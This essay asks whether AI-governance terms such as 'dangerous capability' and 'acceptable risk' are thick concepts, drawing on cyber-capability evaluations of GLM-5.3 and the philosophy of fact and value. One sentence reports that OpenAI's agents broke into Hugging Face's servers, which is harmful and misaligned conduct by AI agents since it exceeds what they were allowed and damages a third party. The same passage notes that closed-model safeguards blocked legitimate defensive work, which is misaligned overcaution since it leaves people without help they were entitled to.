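# Thick Concepts in AI Governance: Whether "Dangerous Capability", "Meaningful Uplift" and "Acceptable Risk" Can Be Separated into Facts and Values

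## The disputed terms and the hope of settling them by measurement

Companies and governments rely heavily on the terms "dangerous capability", "meaningful uplift" and "acceptable risk" in their rules for the most advanced AI systems. Applying one of these terms to a system seems to both describe the system and judge it. Philosophers call such terms thick concepts (the stock examples are "cruel" and "courageous"), and they disagree about whether the factual part can be separated from the judgment. If it can be for the AI terms, laboratories can measure the factual part, and people who disagree about AI policy can at least agree on that part.

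One such dispute arose over GLM-5.3, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai launched in August 2026. It has open weights, which means anyone can download the model's numerical parameters, alter them and run the result on their own machines. Z.ai thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held the weights back for two weeks of further safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

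Anthropic, the American developer whose restricted Mythos Preview model had alarmed security experts in April, then compared that model with GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a set of real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the firm's best result for any openly available model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put it about four months behind the leading American systems. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, in The Straits Times, reports both findings.

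Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed an important threshold and that its open release was a cause for concern. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, agreed about the threshold. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quoted his own description of GLM-5.3 from a few weeks earlier as "the model that crosses that threshold of capability". But he saw little public evidence that much had changed since the release. He thought that even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more incidents and an acceleration but no step change. In April, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had judged in *How scary is Claude Mythos* that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

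Part of this is an ordinary disagreement about the future. Lambert called the other side's view a falsifiable prediction, and when a wave of critical software vulnerabilities came to light in October, he went back to check his own. He mostly stood by it, though nervously, but he changed his mind about the word "fine". He had always expected an expensive and turbulent period of repair. He wrote that "fine" describes that forecast well enough for readers already somber about AI, but understates the turbulence for readers who had not expected it. So readers can judge the same forecast differently depending on what they already expected.

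### The terms as the rules use them

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organization METR's collection of the policies that AI developers publish about severe risks, has examples of the vocabulary in use. The coding-model company Magic commits to "detailed dangerous capability evaluations". California's Senate Bill 53 uses a similar notion, requiring large developers to assess whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

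Microsoft's framework rates a model as high-risk if it gives "a meaningful uplift" to someone with, for example, a science degree who wants to develop and deliver a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with the AI system over a baseline of the tools and knowledge they would have without it. Microsoft attaches no number to "meaningful" because it chose qualitative thresholds, which give it flexibility while the science of assessing these risks is young.

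The plainest wording for "acceptable risk" comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), thresholds establish "clear boundaries for acceptable levels of risk".

### Evaluations, thresholds and frameworks

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Testers can seldom let the system perform the task itself, which might be an attack on a working company, so they set proxy tasks instead. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes two methods that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test hacking ability. One is a set of 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, in fields such as cryptography and reverse engineering. The other is a simulated corporate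 network of about 20 machines, on which the model must carry out a 32-step attack in a scenario named "The Last Ones". AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

The two methods give slightly different results. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, trailed the closed models by about four months on the separate tasks and by about seven on the simulated network. AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on fewer scenarios. When a model stalls on the network, testers cannot tell whether it lacks hacking skill or cannot sustain a long plan. The simulation also lacks the active defenders that a real network would probably have.

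Even hacking ability involves more than one skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pooled about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a range of three to thirteen. Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw. Epoch was unsure whether Mythos is also better at finding flaws. Reported vulnerabilities rose sharply after Mythos appeared, but so did spending on the search for them.

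An evaluation score has no consequences until someone sets a threshold, the level of capability, uplift or risk at which a rule requires action. The simplest thresholds count the computing power used to train a model. Anyone can check them, but the Frontier Model Forum considers them a crude filter, because better algorithms can make a small model risky and many large models are harmless. A rule can instead cap the risk itself, stated as a probability and a size of harm, as aviation regulators do when they limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This is the most direct method but the hardest to apply to AI, because frontier AI lacks aviation's long record of failures from which to estimate risk.

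Most developers have settled on capability thresholds, which name something a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches "High" if its capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before deployment. It reaches "Critical" if it presents a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. Meta starts from catastrophes it has described in advance and asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about.

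A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published policies, nine with capability thresholds and eight with conditions under which the developer would halt development. California now requires large developers to have such a framework. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining "measurable" risk tiers.

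The frameworks share an if-then logic, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) breaks into two steps. The developer first asks whether the model has crossed an "enabling" threshold, meaning it has abilities that could lead to extreme harm if the model were released without further protection. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and asks whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. The first step looks like a question testers can answer, but the second requires the developer to decide how much risk is low enough.

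### Few hands or many

The answers matter because they bear on who should hold the most capable models. Centralizing approaches would limit control of advanced AI to a few actors, through licences for developers or, more centralized still, a single state or international project. Decentralizing approaches would spread control widely, through open models and many competing developers.

The case for central control starts from the fact that nobody can recall an open model. Users can strip out its safeguards and copy it without limit, and AISI speaks of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, also argues that a law cannot both let anyone post any model they like, whatever the government decides about it, and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. He was discussing the FRONTIER Act, which the US representatives Trahan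 and Obernolte introduced in 2026. The bill would create an emergency shutdown power and a licensing scheme for developers above very large thresholds of revenue and AI spending. Mowshowitz had reservations, including that the bill would permanently bar the states from passing their own laws, but he called it a real attempt.

Some developers already impose this kind of control privately. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their models that are most capable of hacking, whereas Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners for two weeks and then released it to everyone.

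Z.ai also defended its choice on security grounds. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source programmers and small security teams need advanced defensive tools, and that a handful of closed-model companies should not control them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a similar case. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, since defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable strength. A recent break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supports their argument. After OpenAI's own agents broke into its servers, its staff turned to open models for help with the investigation because the safeguards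 on closed models had misclassified their work as an attack.

People in more than one camp also worry about power. Wiblin, who foresaw disaster if criminals got hold of Mythos, was deeply uncomfortable with any company or government having unrestricted access to it, including ones he might like.

### From "is" to "ought"

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents companies that run the tests, does not claim that testing can determine how much risk to accept. It wrote that this question extends "beyond technical considerations" to society's values and democratic decisions. This division of labour rests on an old idea in philosophy.

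A descriptive statement reports how things are. "GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts" is descriptive, and anyone can check it against the logs. An evaluative statement praises, condemns or recommends, as in "Z.ai should not have released the weights." The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without explaining how. Later philosophers took from him the lesson that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

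Even if everyone accepts, for example, that GLM-5.3 can build attacks, that users can remove its safeguards, and that criminals will break into more systems because of it, it does not follow that Z.ai should have kept the weights private. That conclusion also requires a rule, for instance that companies ought not to release a model that adds to crime unless it helps defenders more, and a finding that GLM-5.3 does not help defenders more. The finding is descriptive, but the rule is a value judgment. Someone who values open access more highly, or who thinks the burden of proof lies with those who would restrict it, can accept all of these facts and still reject the conclusion.

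Hume's point is only about which conclusions follow from which premises. It does not show that the extra premise is arbitrary, or that people cannot give good and bad reasons for it. Readers often think it does, and so move from a fact-value distinction to a fact-value dichotomy. The distinction is the claim that descriptive and evaluative statements differ in kind. Someone who accepts it can still believe that some statements both describe and evaluate, and that people can reason about values. The dichotomy rules out both beliefs, because it holds that every statement is either descriptive or evaluative, never both, and that reason can settle only the descriptive ones.

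If facts and values form a dichotomy, the sentence "GLM-5.3 is dangerous" must be a factual finding, a value judgment, or a combination of the two that can be separated. Someone who accepts only a distinction between facts and values doesn't have to classify the sentence in any of these ways.

Lambert expects the open release of GLM-5.3 to test both sides' predictions, so that after years of argument over open weights "we will start to get some real answers". The broader hope is that the two sides want much the same things and differ mainly over how great the dangers are, so that measuring those dangers properly would largely resolve the dispute over who should control advanced AI.

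## Thick concepts: words that describe and evaluate at once

Whether measurement can settle disputes depends partly on an argument about thick concepts. Philosophers have debated it for some seventy years, mostly using everyday words such as "rude", "selfish" and "lewd".

The philosopher Bernard Williams coined the phrase "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). A speaker who calls an act bad condemns it but gives almost no idea of what happened, which might have been a theft, a lie or a broken promise. "Bad" therefore expresses a thin concept, as do "good", "right" and "wrong". A speaker who calls an act selfish also condemns it, but tells us that someone put their own interests ahead of other people's. "Selfish" expresses a thick concept because its use seems to involve both a judgement and a substantial description.

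Williams described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". If an act would be cowardly, that is usually a reason against doing it, and whether it would be cowardly depends on the facts. He thought thin concepts only guide action. Philosophers who believe in objective moral facts reject this contrast, since they think whether an act is wrong also depends on the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, it is hard to define thick concepts neutrally beyond saying that they somehow combine evaluation with description.

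R. M. Hare had drawn much the same distinction in *The Language of Morals* (1952), where he separated "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words. He later asked which part of a word's meaning a speaker could change and still be understood. If an enthusiast for free markets starts praising selfishness, people will understand him, because he still means putting oneself first, but if he starts calling generous acts selfish, they will think he has the word wrong. The reverse is true of "good". Someone who calls the torture of his enemies good shocks people because they understand that he is praising it. For Hare, then, the description is more firmly attached to a thick word than the evaluation is, and the opposite holds for a thin word. He knew of exceptions, such as "a good effluent", which is a technical description in manuals on sewage disposal.

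Samuel Scheffler suggested that thickness is a matter of degree. He pointed to "fair", "autonomy" and "well-being", which have more descriptive content than "good" and less than "cruel".

### From "rude" to "bad"

In 1958 Philippa Foot used the thick word "rude" to attack Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". She thought that anyone who accepts that a remark caused offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it was rude. The first claim is a description, but calling a remark rude condemns it, much as calling it bad does. If she was right, a condemnation can follow from a description purely because of what the words mean.

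Hare replied that the same reasoning would work for an ethnic slur. Anyone who accepted that a man was German would have to accept the slur and contempt for him, which is absurd. Because slurs may be a special case, later writers prefer to make the point with words such as "lewd". If "lewd" follows from "overt sexual display" as "rude" follows from the description of the remark, then anyone who admits that a dance was an overt sexual display must admit that it was lewd, and so that it was bad in a way. But many people would call the dance an overt sexual display and see nothing bad in it, without contradicting themselves. So either the step from the description to "lewd" or the step from "lewd" to "bad in a way" must fail, and the parallel step should then fail for "rude". Philosophers call words like "lewd", "chaste" and "blasphemous" objectionable thick terms when they think people ought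 to reject the values that come with them.

This reply may not be enough. Foot had already observed that a person who hates the word "prune" and says only "dried plum" still has prunes in the cupboard. A person who refuses to say "lewd" may likewise be avoiding a word that is true of the dance. The argument therefore depends on whether badness is part of what "lewd" means or only something speakers usually convey by using it. If speakers only convey it, Foot's inference to "rude" can stand, but she has not derived any condemnation from the facts.

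### The outsider

John McDowell asked a different question in a 1981 paper. Foot had looked for a neutral description that guarantees that a thick word applies. McDowell asked whether a neutral description could match the word exactly, covering everything it covers and nothing else. His targets were non-cognitivists such as Hare, who think that moral judgements express attitudes and do not state facts. On their view a thick concept has a factual part, which decides what falls under it, and an attitude towards whatever does. McDowell's argument, which philosophers now call the anti-disentangling argument, has two premises and a conclusion:

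1. If a thick concept splits into a matching neutral description and an attitude, then a person could learn to apply the word correctly, even to new cases, without understanding the point of the praise or blame.
2. No one could learn to apply it correctly in that way.
3. So the concept does not split into a matching neutral description and an attitude.

The second premise rests on a thought experiment in which an outsider writes down everything that a close-knit community calls chaste. The members prize chastity. McDowell thinks that unless she tries to see what they admire, she cannot use her list to predict what they would say about an unfamiliar case or to recognize when one of them has misapplied the word. She need not share their admiration, and may think it silly. Williams agreed, and said that an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of the word.

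Hare thought the outsider could succeed by noticing how the old cases resemble one another and judging new ones by the same resemblances. McDowell's followers answer that the resemblances she needs are themselves evaluative, so she would not find them by looking for neutral ones. They call this claim shapelessness. Margaret Little's example is cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a doctor's inflicting pain during a spinal tap is not. It is hard to say what the first three share and the doctor's act lacks without using the idea of cruelty.

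However, shapelessness may have nothing to do with values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* compares the case to pain. Perhaps no one can say what the pains of all creatures have in common without using the concept of pain, but that would not make "pain" an evaluative word. So the lack of a neutral formula for "cruel" does not prove that a value unites the things we call cruel.

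Williams also thought that people can be experts in applying thick concepts. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains, he held that some people are better than others at seeing that an act would be cowardly, and that someone who takes their advice may make a genuine discovery. He saw no such advisers for thin concepts such as "wrong". Few people who could not follow a professor's argument that abortion is wrong would conclude that it probably is wrong because the professor is qualified. But Williams believed that judgements using thick concepts can be true only from within the outlook that gives those concepts their point, so he did not think an expert on cowardice knows something that holds from every point of view.

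### Taking the words apart

Separability is the view that a thick concept has distinct evaluative and descriptive parts, and inseparability is the view that it fuses them. Many took McDowell to have established inseparability, but Elstein and Hurka (2009) disagree in *From thick to thin*. They accept McDowell's second premise, that nobody can master a word like "courageous" without making evaluations, but reject his first. They argue that McDowell and Williams considered only the crudest way of separating a concept's parts, in which the description alone determines what the word covers and the evaluation is simply added. That may suit an ethnic slur that covers all Germans and adds contempt. Elstein and Hurka propose two other ways to separate description from evaluation.

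In the first, the description limits which kinds of features count, and the evaluation determines which particular features do. Their example is "distributively just", a phrase for fair ways of sharing things out. On their analysis, to call a distribution just is to say that it is good and that it has certain features, as a distribution, that would make any distribution good. The phrase does not specify those features. The description does rule out some uses. Helping a stranger, for example, cannot be distributively just, because it is not a distribution. But the description does not settle whether good distributions have equal shares, as an egalitarian thinks, or shares that follow merit, so people who disagree about this can still be using the same concept.

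They treat one sense of "selfish" the same way. Suppose a person can have 10 units of happiness for himself or bring about 11 for others. A strict impartialist will call it selfish to take the 10. Someone who thinks people may favour themselves to some degree will not, even though both know exactly how much happiness is at stake. That person will still call it selfish to take 10 when others could have had 1,000.

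The second pattern, for words like "courageous", places a further evaluation inside the description. Roughly, a courageous act is good because someone accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous because the survival of Greek civilization was worth more than the evil of their deaths. A man who lets a robber shoot him to save a nickel is foolhardy. Telling courage from foolhardiness requires judging the goal as well as the risk, and people can disagree about goals. Elstein and Hurka imagine a woman who sacrifices her career in a purely symbolic protest against her company's wrongdoing. People who think symbolic acts are valuable in themselves may call her courageous, while people who care only about results will call her foolhardy.

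Jonathan Dancy had objected to an earlier analysis of this kind, arguing that if a word has any descriptive meaning, that meaning can stand alone as a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka accept that it can, but say it is the wrong concept. The descriptive part of "distributively just", for example, covers every distribution when taken on its own, whether just or unjust.

They claim only to have answered one argument against separability. Their reply shows that McDowell's argument does not establish inseparability, because a defender of separability can agree that evaluations help to decide what falls under a thick word. But this defence does little to help anyone who hopes to settle by measurement when such words apply. Someone could separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of "courageous" and measure every risk that the Spartans ran, and still have to decide what defending Greece was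 worth before knowing whether they were courageous. If "dangerous capability" works like "courageous", tests could establish its descriptive part and leave a similar question of value open.

Simon Blackburn argues that thick concepts can be separated into description and evaluation, because critics need to separate them. He considers men who call adult women "cute". In his account, these men respond to an infantile, unthreatening appearance with admiration or desire. A critic wants to say that such an appearance does not merit that response. Blackburn thinks she can say this only if she can describe the appearance without already admiring it, which she could not do if the concept fused description and admiration.

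But the critic may need less than Blackburn supposes. People who think description and evaluation are inseparable in "cute" can still allow that the word implies something descriptive and general, such as having to do with looking infantile and unthreatening, as long as that is not all the word describes. The critic can then argue that nothing of that sort is a reason to admire a grown woman. For this she needs only a rough description that both sides accept.

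Those who think description and evaluation are inseparable in a thick concept still have to explain how it can do both without having two parts. Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compare "brutal" and "bad" to "red" and "coloured". Red is a specific way of being coloured, yet no one can break it down into colour plus some further ingredient. Brutality, they suggest, is likewise a specific way of being bad. The comparison runs into trouble because nothing can be both red and yellow all over, while an act can be both brutal and selfish. Red things also have to be coloured, but many writers think that words such as "rude" can lose their negative force, as when rudeness is called for.

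### Meaning or background

Most participants in this debate assume that the judgement is part of what a thick word means. Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the Stanford entry, disagrees. He thinks a person who says "Isolde is chaste" is mainly saying that Isolde shows a certain kind of sexual restraint. The speaker takes it for granted that such restraint is good, and listeners pick this up because they know that people who use the word mostly approve of what it describes. Väyrynen calls this approval "not at issue" because it normally stays in the background unless someone challenges it.

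Some linguistic evidence supports the more common view that evaluation is part of a thick term's meaning. A speaker who says that mocking an insecure person for fun is cruel and not bad in any way seems to contradict herself. The simplest explanation is that "cruel" means, among other things, bad in some way.

Väyrynen's case begins with denials and questions. Someone who says "Isolde isn't married" or asks "Is Isolde married?" is not committed to her being married. If approval were part of what "chaste" asserts, a speaker should likewise be able to avoid expressing it by denying that Isolde is chaste or asking whether she is. But people who object to the word are reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask "Is Isolde chaste?", so the approval seems to remain in both. It resembles the assumption in "Do you regret joining the Communist party?" that the person joined.

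A second kind of evidence comes from speakers who set the evaluation aside. Someone might complain that a carnival was fun but not lewd, and hope that it will be lewd next year. She uses the word without disapproval. Many speakers accept sentences like this, which is hard to explain if disapproval is part of the word's meaning.

Brent Kyle, who defends the common view, answers each of Väyrynen's examples with "chaste" separately. He argues that people tend to hear "not chaste" as "unchaste", another word that objectors avoid, just as they hear "not happy" as "unhappy". He also argues that a person who sees nothing good in sexual restraint should conclude that nobody is chaste, so if she asked whether Isolde is, she would misleadingly suggest that the answer might be yes. Väyrynen needs only one mechanism where Kyle needs several, which counts in Väyrynen's favour if the rest is equal. But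 intuitions about such sentences are less firm than either side would like, and the carnival example remains awkward for Kyle.

If Väyrynen is right, people can separate the evaluation from a thick word just as they can separate any background assumption from a remark, so thick concepts would pose no special threat to the distinction between facts and values. Writing a neutral definition of "cruel" might still be impossible. Väyrynen accepts that such definitions are rarely available, and thinks this is partly because what counts as cruel or rude varies with the context.

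### What ordinary speakers accept

In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) studied ordinary speakers to find out whether the evaluation in a thick term behaves like part of its meaning or like a hint. People can usually take back a hint. Someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" suggests that some are left, but she can add without contradiction that she may have eaten them all. She can't say without contradiction that Tom is a bachelor and add that she doesn't mean he is unmarried, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

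The two researchers showed 868 English speakers sentences in which a speaker says something and then takes part of it back. Participants rated whether she had contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). The researchers excluded 89 people who failed a short training round on the word "contradict" and divided the other 779 into seven groups, each shown a different kind of sentence. Four groups saw thick terms describing a person's behaviour or character. Six of the terms were negative (such as "rude" and "cruel") and six were positive (such as "friendly" and "honest").

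| What the speaker takes back | Average contradiction rating |
|---|---|
| Part of a word's meaning (a couch is furniture) | 7.33 |
| The criticism in a negative thick term, of behaviour | 7.29 |
| The criticism in a negative thick term, of character | 7.21 |
| The praise in a positive thick term, of character | 6.22 |
| The praise in a positive thick term, of behaviour | 5.98 |
| A hint that a phrase usually carries ("some" for "not all") | 3.04 |
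| A hint that depends on the occasion | 2.70 |

Taken together, the thick terms scored significantly lower than the cases of plain meaning and significantly higher than the hints, so neither theory predicted the result exactly. But they scored less than one point below the cases of plain meaning and more than three and a half points above the hints. Willemsen and Reuter conclude that their data favour the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning.

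The survey is strong evidence against the idea that "rude" merely hints at disapproval. It is weaker evidence against Väyrynen, who also thinks that speakers cannot directly take back the evaluation and expects sentences that try to do so to sound wrong. His own evidence comes from indirect cases like the lewd carnival, which the survey did not include. Willemsen and Reuter also left out religious and sexual terms, which philosophers argue about most, to avoid words whose values many people reject. They note that a result favouring the view that evaluation is part of a word's meaning is also compatible with inseparability.

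Every negative term scored higher than the positive term paired with it, a gap that no theory had predicted. For behaviour, "cruel" averaged 8.05 and "honest" 5.12. One explanation is that people can easily imagine too much honesty being bad, and can hardly imagine too much cruelty being good. But that should matter less for character than for single acts, and the gap appeared for both. Willemsen and Reuter also suggest that a negative word does more damage to the person described, so listeners are less willing to excuse a speaker who disowns the criticism.

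Later work suggests that the gap is not limited to thick terms. Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, also found it in other kinds of sentence and for the thin words "good" and "bad". In three more experiments, Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, found that people can use positive words in a deflated way, for acts that are desirable but only what anyone would expect. For example, someone might call a cashier honest for giving the right change without meaning it as much of a compliment. If risk words follow this pattern, it will be harder to call something dangerous and disown the criticism than to call it safe and disown the praise. This is a guess, because Willemsen and Reuter's twelve terms included no risk words.

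### Vague, dual-character and loaded words

A vague word has no sharp boundary. Two people can agree on a man's height to the millimetre and still be unsure whether he is tall, though no value judgement is involved. Agreeing on a cutoff would settle it. Thick words are usually vague as well. Elstein and Hurka imagine a utilitarian who calls a distribution just whenever it results in the most happiness, and they think there may be no settled answer to whether he is misusing the word. But people may go on disagreeing over a thick word even when nothing is vague, as do those who argue over the symbolic protest while knowing exactly what the woman did and what she lost by it.

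Dual-character concepts also combine description and evaluation, but as two independent tests, so a person can pass either one and fail the other. The usual example is "artist". A woman who makes sculptures for a living is an artist in one sense, but a critic may say that she is not an artist in another sense because she does not live up to what an artist ought to be. Some philosophers suspect that "artist" simply has two meanings. "Selfish" does not have two separate tests like this, since its users normally describe and condemn at once.

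Loaded words merely have pleasant or unpleasant associations. Most people like sunny days, but someone who says the afternoon was sunny is only describing the weather. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen studied large collections of text and found that "truly" and "really" often bring out the evaluation in words like "courageous" and "awful". This helps to distinguish such words from descriptive words like "narrow" and value-associated ones like "sunny". The method still needs testing on a wider range of descriptive adjectives.

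The border between thick and loaded words depends partly on whether evaluation is part of a word's meaning or is only conveyed when people use the word. Some philosophers who think that "courageous" conveys praise only in use conclude that there are no thick concepts, only loaded words. Väyrynen keeps the label "thick" for any word that speakers characteristically use both to describe and to evaluate, because "cruel" is much more tightly linked to condemnation than "sunny" is to pleasure.

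### Four places where values can enter

People who call a term value-laden can mean that a value enters at any of four places. Only the first is thickness in the strict sense, because the other three also affect words that neither praise nor condemn.

The first is the word's meaning. A neighbour who says a boy was cruel to his dog has condemned what the boy did. If she does not want to condemn it, she has to use another word or explain herself. Väyrynen would treat the condemnation as background to the remark, but he agrees that it regularly comes with the word.

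Values can also enter through the choice of what to count. Suppose one dental treatment hurts badly for a minute and another aches for a week. Which is more painful depends on how much weight the patient gives to intensity and how much to duration. "Painful" is plausibly a descriptive word, yet a clinic that ranks its treatments by painfulness has to decide what matters to patients. Researchers who measure intelligence face similar choices, and intelligence is itself a thick concept. *Making Intelligence* (2022) treats "intelligence" as a term of praise that also purports to describe what people can do. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) adds that anyone who defines or measures a thick concept builds ethical values into its boundaries and the method of measurement.

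The third place where values can enter is the cut-off. Suppose a city gives free bus travel to older residents and must set a qualifying age. Birth certificates show who is over 65, but whether the line should be 65 or 70 depends on how the council weighs pensioners' freedom to get about against the cost to everyone else. Thick words have cut-offs too. Elstein and Hurka take nepotism to be caring more about one's own children, relative to strangers, than is appropriate. A mother who cares 20 times as much about her child's happiness as about a stranger's is nepotistic if the right ratio is 10 to 1, but not if it is 30 to 1.

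The last is how much evidence people demand before they apply a word. Two people gathering mushrooms may mean the same thing by "edible" and be looking at the same mushroom. One calls it edible after a glance at the cap, while the other wants to check the gills and spores first, because she gives more weight to the danger of poisoning someone than to the loss of a good supper. Philosophers of science call the danger of such errors inductive risk. Her caution reflects her values, but "edible" is still a descriptive word, and the mushroom is edible or poisonous whatever she decides.

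## Putnam's case against a sharp divide between facts and values

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam rejected the whole fact-value dichotomy because of thick words and the way scientists choose their theories. *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (Putnam, 2002) begins with a question that people use to win arguments: "Is that supposed to be a fact or a value judgment?" People who ask it assume that a value judgment can't be a fact and must therefore be subjective, and Putnam rejects both assumptions.

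Putnam accepts a distinction between facts and values. He compares it to the distinction between chemical judgements and all others, which is useful in some contexts but has no deep consequences. "Bread rises because yeast gives off gas" might belong to chemistry, biology or cooking, and nobody minds that it is hard to place. Putnam is also happy to call "robins have feathers" a description and "murder is wrong" an ethical judgement. He objects only when philosophers inflate the distinction into a dichotomy. He took this complaint from the philosopher John Dewey, who called such inflated distinctions "dualisms".

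### What the positivists meant by a fact

Putnam first criticizes Hume's idea of a fact. Hume thought that an idea could represent a fact only by resembling it, roughly as a picture does. When he looked for the wrongness of ingratitude, he found the ungrateful person's ill will or indifference and the spectator's feeling of blame, but nothing that an idea of wrongness could resemble. He concluded that the wrongness was not a fact.

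The logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, divided statements into three groups. Some are true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and the positivists included mathematics in this group. Others are factual, because observation can test them. The positivists called the rest meaningless, including all of ethics. In 1928 Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, held that anyone could in principle translate a factual statement into statements about a person's own sense experiences. Ethics fails this test, but so does much of physics, since nobody has a sense experience of an electron. By 1938 Carnap had relaxed this requirement and accepted words like "electron" and "charge" as long as the theory containing them, taken as a whole, predicted experience better than people could without it.

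Putnam thinks this concession defeats the positivists' argument. If we can test only whole theories against experience, we can't check sentences one at a time to see which are factual. W. V. Quine had already argued that nobody can sort the sentences of science neatly into facts and conventions of language. He described science as a grey fabric, black with fact and white with convention. The economist Vivian Walsh added that, for all the positivists could show, the fabric might also be red with values.

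The old idea of a fact also left out much ordinary description. Putnam imagines Carnap questioning a historian who calls a Roman emperor cruel and says she means it as a description. Carnap counts "blue" and "hot" as observation words, but he could not count "cruel" as one because there is no very simple test for it. Nor is it a theoretical word like "charge", which physicists introduced to explain and predict what they measure. Carnap would have to call it nonsense, though the historian has told her readers something about the emperor.

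This is a good argument against the positivists, but it removes only one reason for believing in the dichotomy. Walsh's remark leaves open the possibility that values are in the fabric, but does not show that they are. Later philosophers have defended a divide on other grounds. Bernard Williams held that a finished physics could describe the world as it is apart from any observer, and that ethical statements are true only relative to some social world. Putnam replies that this line does not separate facts from values. On Williams's view, "grass is green" is not true independently of observers either, so it falls on the same side as "Peter is cruel". Anyone defending a dichotomy between facts and values has to find a line that puts the colour of grass on one side and cruelty on the other.

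*The Last Collapse?* (2022), a review in Philosophy of Science, objects that Putnam, in his history, overlooks interesting motives behind the positivist movement and disregards an enormous literature on descriptive and evaluative statements. Rosiak-Zięba (2018), in *On Entanglement of Fact and Value in the Views of Hilary Putnam*, complains that he concentrates on Carnap, barely mentions disagreements among the positivists, and leaves out a later essay in which Quine himself kept ethics apart from science. Most of these objections do little harm to Putnam's argument, because Carnap's tests were too strict for "cruel" whatever his motives were. Quine's later view matters more because, if he was consistent, a philosopher can give up the neat division between fact and convention and still keep one between science and ethics.

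### Values inside science

Putnam next argues that scientists could not establish facts without relying on values. Suppose a physicist plots ten measurements on a graph. Endlessly many curves pass through all ten points, and some swing wildly between them. She draws the smooth one because she thinks a simple hypothesis is more reasonable to believe than a contorted one. Philosophers call simplicity, coherence and similar standards epistemic values because they guide what people believe. Putnam counts judgements about them as judgements of what ought to be, in this case how people ought to reason. He reports that Carnap spent much of his energy from the early 1950s trying, without success, to replace such judgements with an algorithm for choosing hypotheses.

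Putnam argues that no one can independently check the claim that epistemic values are respectable because they, unlike other values, lead to the truth. To find out how often the simpler theory is true, we need to know which theories are true, and we have to use simplicity, coherence and past success to decide that. He admits that justifying these values this way is circular but calls it "justification enough for most of us". He is not sceptical about science, and thinks its standards are better than relying on the authority of a preacher or a political party.

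If relying on values made a judgement subjective, physics would be subjective too. Putnam concludes that objectivity does not always mean describing objects correctly. He thinks mathematics is objective without describing any objects, so ethics might be as well.

The weak point in Putnam's argument is the step from epistemic values to ethical ones. Steven Yearley's review of the book, "A split path to a single unified truth" (*Times Higher Education*, 2003), accepts that simplicity is a value but observes that it is "not yet an ethical value". Putnam agrees that the two kinds of value serve different concerns. A physicist can prefer a smooth curve without caring who benefits from it. The argument therefore shows that a judgement can involve values and still be objective, which defeats one common reason for dismissing ethics, but it does not show that ethical judgements are objective or that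 moral and political values affect what scientists find. People who think the consequences of error bring moral values into science need a separate argument.

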